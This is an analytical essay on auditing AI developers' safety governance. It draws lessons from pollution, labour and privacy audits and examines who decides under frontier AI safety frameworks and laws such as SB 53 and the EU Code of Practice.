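| Before the audit | After passing the chart check | After a clean result | After an adverse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 7.3% | 62% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 24% | 87% |

Two auditors could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about the training lead, because one started out more suspicious than the other. No existing survey of AI developers could give them a starting figure. The auditor should report the evidence separately from her overall judgement, so that a reader who started out more or less suspicious than she did can reach a different view.

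Reducing false alarms does more to make an adverse result convincing than catching more cases does. If the auditor caught every lead who still directed the testers but kept the 10% rate of false alarms, an adverse result would indicate a 70% probability that the lead still directed them. If she still caught only 70% of such leads but cut false alarms to 2%, the probability would be 89%. She might do this by requiring a written record to support each account, although she would then reject some true accounts that had no record.

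A second test would also help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it had the same error rates, an adverse result would raise the probability from 62% to 92%, and a clean result would lower it to 36%. Findings from two testers who heard the same rumour are closer to one piece of evidence than two, and a language model that summarises their interviews adds no new evidence.

By the same reasoning, a person's place in the network is weak evidence of whether they direct the testers. Suppose that 90% of leads who still direct the testers are the most central person in the messages, but so are 70% of leads who only advise them. Finding that a lead is the most central person would raise the probability that they still direct the testers from 19.2% to about 23%. Finding that the lead told a tester to drop a test, and that the tester then dropped it, would raise it much more, because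 a lead who only advises would seldom send such a message.

### Wording a finding and hearing the reply

At 62%, the auditor has reason to keep investigating but not enough evidence to announce that the training lead controls the tests. She should record what she observed, what she infers from it and what she could not check.

*Multiscale Euclidean Network Trajectories* (2026) is a good example of restraint in interpreting message records. Its analysis of the Enron emails found a sharp shift on 10 December 2001, just after the company filed for bankruptcy. A vice president contributed more to one side of the shift than anyone else, but the paper describes only a shift between two groups of employees during a crisis, because the job records did not support anything more specific.

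After a clean result, an auditor might be tempted to write, "The training lead has no influence over safety testing." A more accurate finding would be:

> We traced 59 randomly selected decisions made between January and June and found none in which testers acted on a direction from the training lead. We had no access to private phones, and some steered decisions may have left no record.

For an adverse result, "The training lead secretly runs safety testing" claims too much. The auditor could write instead:

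In four of the twelve decisions about pass marks, testers changed the mark after a message from the training lead and before the head of testing had seen it. The training lead says she was correcting errors. Test records support her explanation in one case, but we could not confirm it in the other three.

The second version includes a numerator, a denominator and the lead's explanation. It makes no claim about her motives, which the audit doesn't need to establish.

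The auditor needs the training lead's reply before she can write that finding. Similarly, under rules from 2006, official inquiries in the United Kingdom can't publish significant criticism of someone without first sending a warning letter and giving that person a reasonable chance to respond. Asking for a response is fair to the person and reduces false alarms. The Enron employee whose change of email address looked like a turning point could have explained it in one sentence.

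The training lead can give a useful reply only if she knows which decisions are in question, sees the messages the auditor is relying on, and has time to look for records of her own. The auditor should secure copies of the files before contacting her, in case anyone tries to alter or delete them. Witnesses may need to stay anonymous, which can leave an accused person with few specifics to respond to, as happened at the Washington Metro. Messages help because the auditor can show the lead her own words without revealing who raised the concern.

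A bare denial shouldn't change the probability much, since most people would deny the accusation whether or not it was true. An explanation that the auditor can check is much more useful. If the training lead says that she told Ben to drop a test because it was crashing the computers, the crash reports should show it. If they do, the auditor should also reconsider similar messages, because the same fault may explain them.

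If the evidence is still mixed after the reply, the auditor can write the finding about the company, which made the promise in its safety framework and could have kept better records. The training lead should still see the draft, because everyone in a small team will know who it is about.

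## Why auditors settle for formal evidence

An auditor can check an organisation chart in a few minutes, but tracing 40 decisions and interviewing a whole team takes weeks, and she may still have to report that the evidence is mixed. Auditing standards favour the better evidence that comes from tracing and interviews, but the way organisations buy audits often rewards the quicker checks.

### What the client pays for

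In most private audits, the organisation under audit chooses the auditor, pays her and decides whether to hire her again. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $50,000 a year from the AI company in the invented case, and expects to keep the contract for four more years if the company passes. An adverse finding puts $200,000 at risk. Suppose also that if she wrongly passes the company, there is a 2% chance of exposure, and that exposure would cost her $2 million in lawsuits and lost clients. The expected cost of a false pass is then only $40,000. Few auditors would do this calculation, and many would report honestly whatever the result. But audit firms that lose clients shrink, so over time more of the work goes to auditors whom clients find easy to work with.

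Formal evidence lets an auditor please the client without lying. She could ruin her career by writing that the testers ignore the training lead when she knows they don't. She can please the client just as much by writing that the training lead holds no post in testing, which is true. If trouble follows, she can produce the chart, the memo and a dated record that she inspected both. Interviews protect her less because she would have to defend her judgement of each witness.

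The auditor and the client also agree in advance on what the audit will cover, and usually on the fee. If the contract covers only the company's testing policy, the auditor isn't paid to interview the testers, and a competitor who leaves out interviews can quote a lower price. Some limit is reasonable, since no company would pay for an unlimited investigation, but readers may see only the conclusion and assume that the auditor looked at more than she did.

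Auditors tend to fill gaps in the evidence with *management representations*, statements by the organisation's own managers that the auditor accepts as evidence. Some are unavoidable, because only the managers know whether they have told the auditor everything. Under ISA 580, the international auditing standard on written representations, auditors must obtain them but can't treat them as sufficient evidence on their own. They are still tempting, because a letter stating that "the training lead has no role in safety testing" provides an answer to the question the other evidence left open, takes almost no effort to obtain, and shifts some of the blame to whoever signed it.

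### Power's critique and the case for paperwork

The best-known account of where these habits lead is *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power. In the 1980s and early 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Power argued that auditors could not easily judge much of this work directly, so organisations first had to make themselves auditable by producing targets, procedures and records. Auditors then checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling its work, which Power called "the control of control", and looked less at the work itself.

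Power thought that audits of this kind could fail in two ways. Staff may keep the auditors occupied with paperwork that has little to do with the work, which is a form of decoupling. Or staff may concentrate on whatever the audit measures, and the work may get worse as a result. For example, a safety team might run many short tests that are easy to document and give up the open-ended probing that finds unexpected problems. Power also observed that when a scandal reveals a failed audit, people blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits, partly because nobody ever said clearly what an audit could detect.

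Power's book interprets British institutions and doesn't measure how many audits are empty. It can also make paperwork look less useful than it is. Without written checklists, the Washington Metro's auditors would have had no procedure to compare with the managers' orders. A written procedure also applies on days when no auditor is present, and an employee can point to it when a manager tells her to skip a step. An auditor may even learn more about a safety team from a year of test logs than from one afternoon watching it.

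The value of a documented commitment as evidence seems to depend on outside oversight. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act that had committed to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators monitored them closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. A written policy is therefore weakest as evidence at the organisations that most need an audit. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

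### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the audited party pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an annual audit, and most hire a private firm to do it. The auditors visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

Despite strong safeguards on paper, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported, because plants paid too little for audits. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said an audit could cost as little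 as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
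2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

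Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants that had stayed in the old system. The auditors there did not know that anyone might check their work.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers' readings were over the limit 59% of the time. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to pass without looking unusual. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

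| Plants | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false passes. The reform cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report a pass at a plant under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from choosing more honest firms.

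About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extreme readings at plants in the old system. Capping those readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

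Formal compliance, measured as the share of readings within the legal limit, rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because an honest report put them at the greatest risk of penalties. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was under one and a half times the limit. An auditor who counted only passes and fails would have missed most of the environmental benefit.

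The researchers tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If the fund had paid auditors more and changed nothing else, they could have kept the money and continued to invent readings. With backchecks alone, plants could still have hired auditors known for leniency. The experiment also lasted just two years, and over a longer period the engineers might begin to collude with the auditors.

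In the invented example, random assignment would remove most of the $200,000 that the auditor risks by reporting a problem. If a backcheck always exposed a false pass, a 20% chance of a backcheck would raise the expected cost of a false pass from $40,000 to $400,000.

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. A second auditor who only reviewed the training lead's organisation chart would repeat the first auditor's mistake. A more useful backcheck would have the second auditor trace a random fifth of the same decisions without seeing the first auditor's answers.

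### Who is on the audit team

What auditors report depends partly on who pays for the audit and who is on the audit team. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers, all conducted by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, or when one of them had audited the supplier before.

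Experience can help an auditor find problems that the paperwork does not show. For example, managers of these auditors said that experience teaches how to detect child labour at a factory even if no children are there during the audit. Auditors who return to a factory know it better, but they may look for the same problems as last time or have become friendly with its managers.

Short and colleagues had no independent count of the violations at each factory, so they could not measure how many each team missed. Their study was also observational, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the result on payment is consistent with the one from Gujarat.

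The result on returning auditors poses a problem for anyone looking for informal influence, because learning how a team works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. An audit firm could also replace the auditors but pass on their notes, although the new auditors might then adopt their predecessors' assumptions.

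*Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) found that conditions at suppliers were more likely to improve after monitoring when the auditors were highly trained, when buyers took a cooperative approach, and when the suppliers also faced pressure to comply in their own countries. Like the Clean Air Act study, this suggests that an audit works better when someone outside it also cares about the result.

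### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, some of whom could not escape because of locked emergency exits and barred windows. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard created by Social Accountability International, according to that organisation's *Q & A* (2012). Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* that two inspectors had visited and that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety.

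Other auditors had passed the factory too. KiK, a German clothing chain that bought from Ali Enterprises, said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that an independent firm had audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety findings remained. The last audit was in December 2011.

RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards show very different conditions. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that the factory had fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Both accounts could be true if the factory had prepared for the audit and the auditors accurately recorded what they saw. Barred windows are harder to explain this way, unless the factory installed the bars after the audit.

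People also disagreed about how the fire started. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* quoted a business leader who blamed sabotage and a labour campaigner who said the factory had broken every law. In 2020, a Karachi court convicted two men of arson. But arson wouldn't explain why so many workers could not get out, which a safety audit should have examined.

The SA8000 standard itself may have been part of the problem. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, described SA8000 certification as the result of an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. RINA says that the accreditation body significantly revised the standard after the fire, particularly on fire safety. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that RINA refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have led to payments to the victims' families and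 required RINA to improve its auditing.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Karachi auditors at least applied an external standard, whereas Facebook's assessors used criteria specific to the company. A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have a qualified outsider assess it every two years. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the assessments.

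PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants*, made public in 2018, covers the two years to February 2017. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. But according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK*, Facebook had known since late 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained users' data. In *FOIA Cases*, EPIC, a privacy group that sought PwC's assessments under freedom-of-information law, puts the number of people affected at 87 million.

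Associated Press' *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) reports that heavy redactions in the published report left it unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the leaks. Either PwC lacked this important fact, or it knew and the audit criteria may have allowed a clean conclusion anyway.

The report's wording makes the second possibility plausible. PwC examined "Management's Assertion", Facebook's own statement about its privacy programme, "based on Company-specific criteria". Because this was an attestation engagement, PwC could have taken a weak criterion from Facebook's statement. PwC's report for the previous two years listed its procedures as inquiry, observation and inspection, which would not have corrected a weak criterion.

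PwC had noticed a related weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. Facebook required device makers to complete a certification process before using its data, but gave PwC little evidence that it checked their claims. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook responded by changing the assessment standard, as the company explained in a 2018 letter to Senator Ron Wyden. Facebook may have had other reasons for the change, but a company that can rewrite the standard it is assessed against can remove a finding without changing its practices.

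### The 2019 order

In 2019, the US government accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order in three ways, including failing to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address the risks (FTC). Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order. Under the new order (FTC, 2019), no finding in an assessment may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Respondent's management". In a public fact sheet, the FTC instead wrote that the assessor must not rely "solely" on what management says, which would be a much easier test to pass.

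"Primarily" still leaves room for argument, because nobody can weigh an interview against a letter on a scale. Several other clauses are easier to check:

- The assessor must identify the documents, tests and interviews behind its conclusions and explain why they are sufficient.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, and must report serious data incidents to it within 30 days of confirming them.
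- The order lists what the privacy programme must contain, and the assessor has to judge each part.
- The FTC must approve the assessor, and Facebook can't remove it without the votes of most members of a committee of independent directors.
- The assessor must keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC on request, even if they are confidential.

These clauses address both possible explanations for the clean report of 2017. Facebook would now break the order by staying silent about a leak, and it can't choose the criteria alone. But the order is weaker than the Gujarat reform in some ways. Facebook still selects the assessor, subject to approval, and the order doesn't provide for a central fund to pay the assessor or a second team to repeat a random sample of the assessor's work.

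The order still relies on management's word in other places. Facebook's chief executive must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and may rely on certifications from staff. Such a certification is weak evidence that the programme works, but it gives whoever signs it a reason to ask questions first.

There is little evidence on whether the clause has changed later assessments. The consulting firm Protiviti carried out one under the new order, and MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that it did so without relying on the assertions of Facebook's management. That statement proves little, because the order requires every assessor to make a similar one. Better evidence is that Protiviti used principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and reported gaps and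 weaknesses along with progress. But the assessor, the criteria and the legal pressure on Facebook had all changed at about the same time, so the clause may be only part of the reason.

In May 2023, the FTC cited gaps reported in the new assessment when it proposed tighter restrictions on the company, which had renamed itself Meta. Meta contested the proposal.

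## What AI safety frameworks and laws require of people and decisions

A regulator wrote the terms of Facebook's 2019 order, but AI developers have mostly written their own safety rules, which some governments now require them to follow. An auditor of an AI developer therefore starts with the company's own promises about who decides what, and a company that promised little can comply without doing much.

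A duty can require a document, adherence to that document, or a result. If a company must publish a policy on who approves new models, a copy of the policy is enough to show compliance. If it must follow the policy, the auditor has to find out who really approved the models. If it must give safety staff enough independence to report bad news, it could have perfect paperwork and still fail to do so.

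### Who decides at five developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety frameworks. The table below covers five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). For the other three, the table follows the 2025 texts as described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025).

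| Developer | Who | Power | Can documents alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead | They show who signed, not who decided |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Normally learn of the decision afterwards, but must approve it themselves if it relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with competitors' | Yes for the approval, no for how much the comparison mattered |
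| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approves the choice of outside reviewers and can request an outside review | Yes |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | They show the advice, not how freely the group gave it |
| OpenAI | Leadership | Accepts or rejects the advice, and can decide without it | They show the recorded decision |
| OpenAI | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees these decisions; the board can reverse them | Yes for the power; minutes may show its use |
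| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate" governance body | Reviews changes to the framework | Not unless the company names the body |
| Meta | A leadership team | Approves development and release | They show the approval |
| xAI | No clearly identified decision-maker | The company "may" temporarily shut a system down if it judges the risk unjustifiable | No |

Anthropic is the most specific about people. Its Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation, approves releases and receives reports of non-compliance. An auditor who is unsure what a clause means might therefore have to ask the person whose work she is checking. As a partial safeguard, staff can also report problems to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer must reach a member of the board. The board gets quarterly updates on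 all reports, including unfounded ones.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside Anthropic's board that is meant to hold the company to its public mission. In April 2026, it gained the right to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But it normally hears about a risk decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own leaders, makes recommendations that top management can reject. Disagreements are the best evidence here too, so an auditor should look for recommendations that management rejected, or that the group changed after talking to management.

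Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework removed details that an auditor could check. Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.0 named three councils, while version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function". An auditor can ask a named council for its minutes, but almost any meeting of managers could count as an appropriate function. Google DeepMind has since published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which adds a section on governance, according to a summary of the changes, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The criticism of version 3.0 may therefore be out of date.

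The invented company in the reassigned-lead example forbids whoever leads a model's training from directing its safety tests. Real frameworks seldom include such a rule. Anthropic's policy leaves risk assessments to "internal subject matter experts" and doesn't require them to work apart from the people who train the model. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies had not documented any structural separation between the people who assess risks and the people who make decisions. At many developers, a training lead who directed the safety tests might not be breaking any published promise, so an auditor could discover everything about her influence and still have to report that the company complied.

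### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from a proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. For each criterion, a company could score between 0% (no mention) and 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two others checked every score for consistency.

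| Developer | Overall | Governance | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 10% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to the difficulty of the subject. The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best provisions would have earned 75%. This makes sense, because a company can copy a risk committee or an internal audit department from banking without solving a new scientific problem.

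The low totals need careful interpretation because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding benchmark and scored only the published frameworks. A company that does good work but writes little about it would score badly. *AI Lab Watch*, which used a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, although their scores are almost the same in this study. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it.

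A larger limitation for judging substantive compliance is that the researchers could settle all 65 criteria by reading a document. They acknowledge that a company could therefore raise its score by publishing a better promise and then ignoring it. They also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, so Anthropic's 34% score does not describe the policy now in force.

### The limit on Anthropic's compliance review

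Only G42 scored higher than Anthropic on external audit, because G42 had promised annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic had promised a third-party review about once a year, but the review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues objected that nobody would then assess whether the company had judged the risks correctly or whether its safeguards worked.

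Under version 3.4 of its policy, which was rewritten in 2026, Anthropic still commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The policy still excludes substantive outcomes from that review.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow review. There is no agreed way to measure whether the risk from a new AI model is acceptably low, so two competent reviewers could examine the same model and disagree. They are much more likely to agree on whether the chief executive approved a risk report before a deadline. Stating the review's limits openly is also better than presenting it as a broad one. A reviewer who had to vouch for the safety of every model might rely on the company's own experts, and the result would sound more reassuring than the evidence justified.

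Small procedural failures can also lead to more important ones. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late, which hardly matters. But the same review found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Tests like that could make a dangerous model look safe, although Anthropic judged the risk to be low. The company then extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be right, but the longer interval also made the deadline easier to meet.

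The argument against the limit is that readers may take a clean review as evidence of safety, even though a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. The words "main" and "focus" also leave room to choose which commitments the reviewer examines.

Anthropic partly addresses this by separately planning outside reviews of its *risk reports*, the assessments it publishes every three to six months. The reviewers comment on substance, including whether the reasoning is sound, whether they disagree with any key claims, and what would reduce the risks further. Neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company has to arrange such a review only if the Trust requests it, or if the report both covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and omits from its public version information that an outside researcher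 would need. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is that capable. In other cases, the policy describes outside review as something the company will "work toward", and calls it an experiment.

Even together, the two reviews could miss that the training lead told the testers which tests to drop. The compliance reviewer might check only that the right people signed, and the risk reviewer might check only that the report was well argued.

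Anthropic's policy gives the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Its wording does not prevent the compliance reviewer from asking whether those two people really made a decision, because that is a question about procedure, while whether a model is safe is a substantive outcome. The reviewer could trace a few decisions and interview staff, or only collect signatures, and either approach would keep the review within procedure. The annual review could therefore be formal or substantive depending on the criterion someone writes for it, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish either the criterion or the review.

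### Laws that refer to the frameworks

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar design. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

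| Source | Duty | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers internal governance, among other things | A document |
| SB 53 | Follow the published framework | Adherence |
| SB 53 | Make no materially false or misleading statement about following it | Adherence in effect, since a false claim to comply is a breach in itself |
| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | A document |
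| SB 53 | Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and don't retaliate | A procedure and a result |
| RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | A document and adherence |
| RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | A document |
| SB 315 | Have an audit every year from 2028 | A document, which may be evidence of adherence |
| EU Code | Write a framework, follow it and regularly assess how well it is working | A document and adherence |
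| EU Code | Allocate responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risks | Mostly a document |
| EU Code | Give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power | A result |
| EU Code | Promote a healthy risk culture | A result |

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks as well as write them, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies must describe their approach to internal governance, but the law doesn't prescribe one, so a framework could comply without covering the separation of trainers and testers. The maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered by the duty, so bad publicity may worry managers more.

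A legal duty to follow a safety framework requires only what the framework says. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework, and vague wording makes this worse. If xAI promises only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, it keeps that promise whether or not it does so. The law might even encourage such wording, since a company can be fined for breaking a firm commitment. There is little evidence of this so far. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places between February and August 2025, but that was before California's governor signed SB 53 in September.

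After SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it gave a reason other than the law: if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. An auditor can more easily check an honest weak promise than an ambitious one that everyone privately expects to lapse, but the public learns less from the check.

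SB 53 puts some pressure on companies that weaken a framework, because they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. An auditor can easily confirm that a company gave a justification, but not whether it was the real reason for the change.

Some companies also have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) explained that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

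An auditor has to establish which document she is auditing against. If OpenAI's managers skipped a step that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California might be unable to fine the company for failing to follow its SB 53 framework. The company could still have broken the law if it had publicly claimed to follow the step, because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic's annual procedural review covers its voluntary policy, so a clean result would not by itself show that the company had followed its legal framework.

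### Responsibility and risk culture in the EU Code

Of these laws and codes, the EU Code comes closest to the rule in the reassigned-lead example. Its signatories commit to dividing responsibility for serious risks among the board, senior executives and operational teams. One way to meet this commitment is to assign a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, to support and monitor risk management. That executive must not also be responsible for the core business that could create the risk, such as research or product development.

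This is a formal criterion, because an auditor could check it from a list of executives and their duties. Under the Code, a company with the listed arrangements is presumed to have met the commitment. That gives companies certainty, but it could protect a company that has changed only its organisation chart.

The commitments on resources and culture cover some of what the chart leaves out. If the chief risk officer has to ask the head of research for computing time, the company may not have given her enough resources, whatever her title. The Code also lists signs of a successful risk culture. Staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, have incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and be independent enough to make unbiased assessments. Anonymous surveys should show that they know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.

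These signs are much closer to what an auditor of informal influence wants to know, but they are harder to judge. A company can also reduce them to paperwork by surveying its staff every year, filing the results and changing nothing. A useful audit would compare the survey results with a few real disagreements and find out what happened to the people who raised them.

The Code also distinguishes *adherence* from *adequacy* in a company's regular assessment of its own framework. Adherence is whether the company did what the framework required, and adequacy is whether the framework is good enough. Assessing both is better than checking adherence alone, because a company can faithfully follow a bad rule. But the company makes both judgments itself, so for an outside auditor the assessment is a management representation.

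### The conditions on OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has further obligations that come from neither its frameworks nor the laws on AI. In October 2025, it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge the change. They let it proceed on conditions, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee:

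- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the business develops and releases its models.
- It can require safeguards, or stop a release altogether, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend meetings of the business's board as an observer, but can't be a director of the business.
- On safety and security, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

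An auditor can check the condition on the chair by comparing the two boards' lists of directors. The condition keeps the chair formally separate from the business, but it doesn't separate the two boards. When the conditions took effect, nearly everyone else on the nonprofit's board was also a director of the business.

Documents can also prove that the committee has the power to stop a release, but they are less helpful in showing whether it would use that power. The auditor could look for releases that the committee delayed or changed, and for plans that staff altered because they expected the committee to object. If management always tells the committee about a release after announcing the date, the committee probably has less power than it appears to.

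The condition on the directors' reasoning is the hardest to audit, because it concerns why people voted as they did. Minutes recording that "the directors considered only the mission" would prove very little. A decision that cost the business money would be better evidence, together with a record of what the directors had been told about the cost. Even then, a director might have chosen safety because an accident would be bad for shareholders, and an auditor could not easily distinguish that motive from concern for the mission.

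### Verifying compliance with SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a large group with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the idea behind SB 53. The law relies on AI companies to design suitable safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because the companies have much of the relevant expertise. It also gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The report supports this approach but calls the law only a first step. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

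The report also treats the level of detail in frameworks as an open choice for California, and much of what anyone can verify will depend on that choice. If a framework only has to mention "internal governance", an inspector can only confirm that the words are there. An inspector could check actual release decisions against a framework that has to name the people who approve a release and those who must stay out of the decision.

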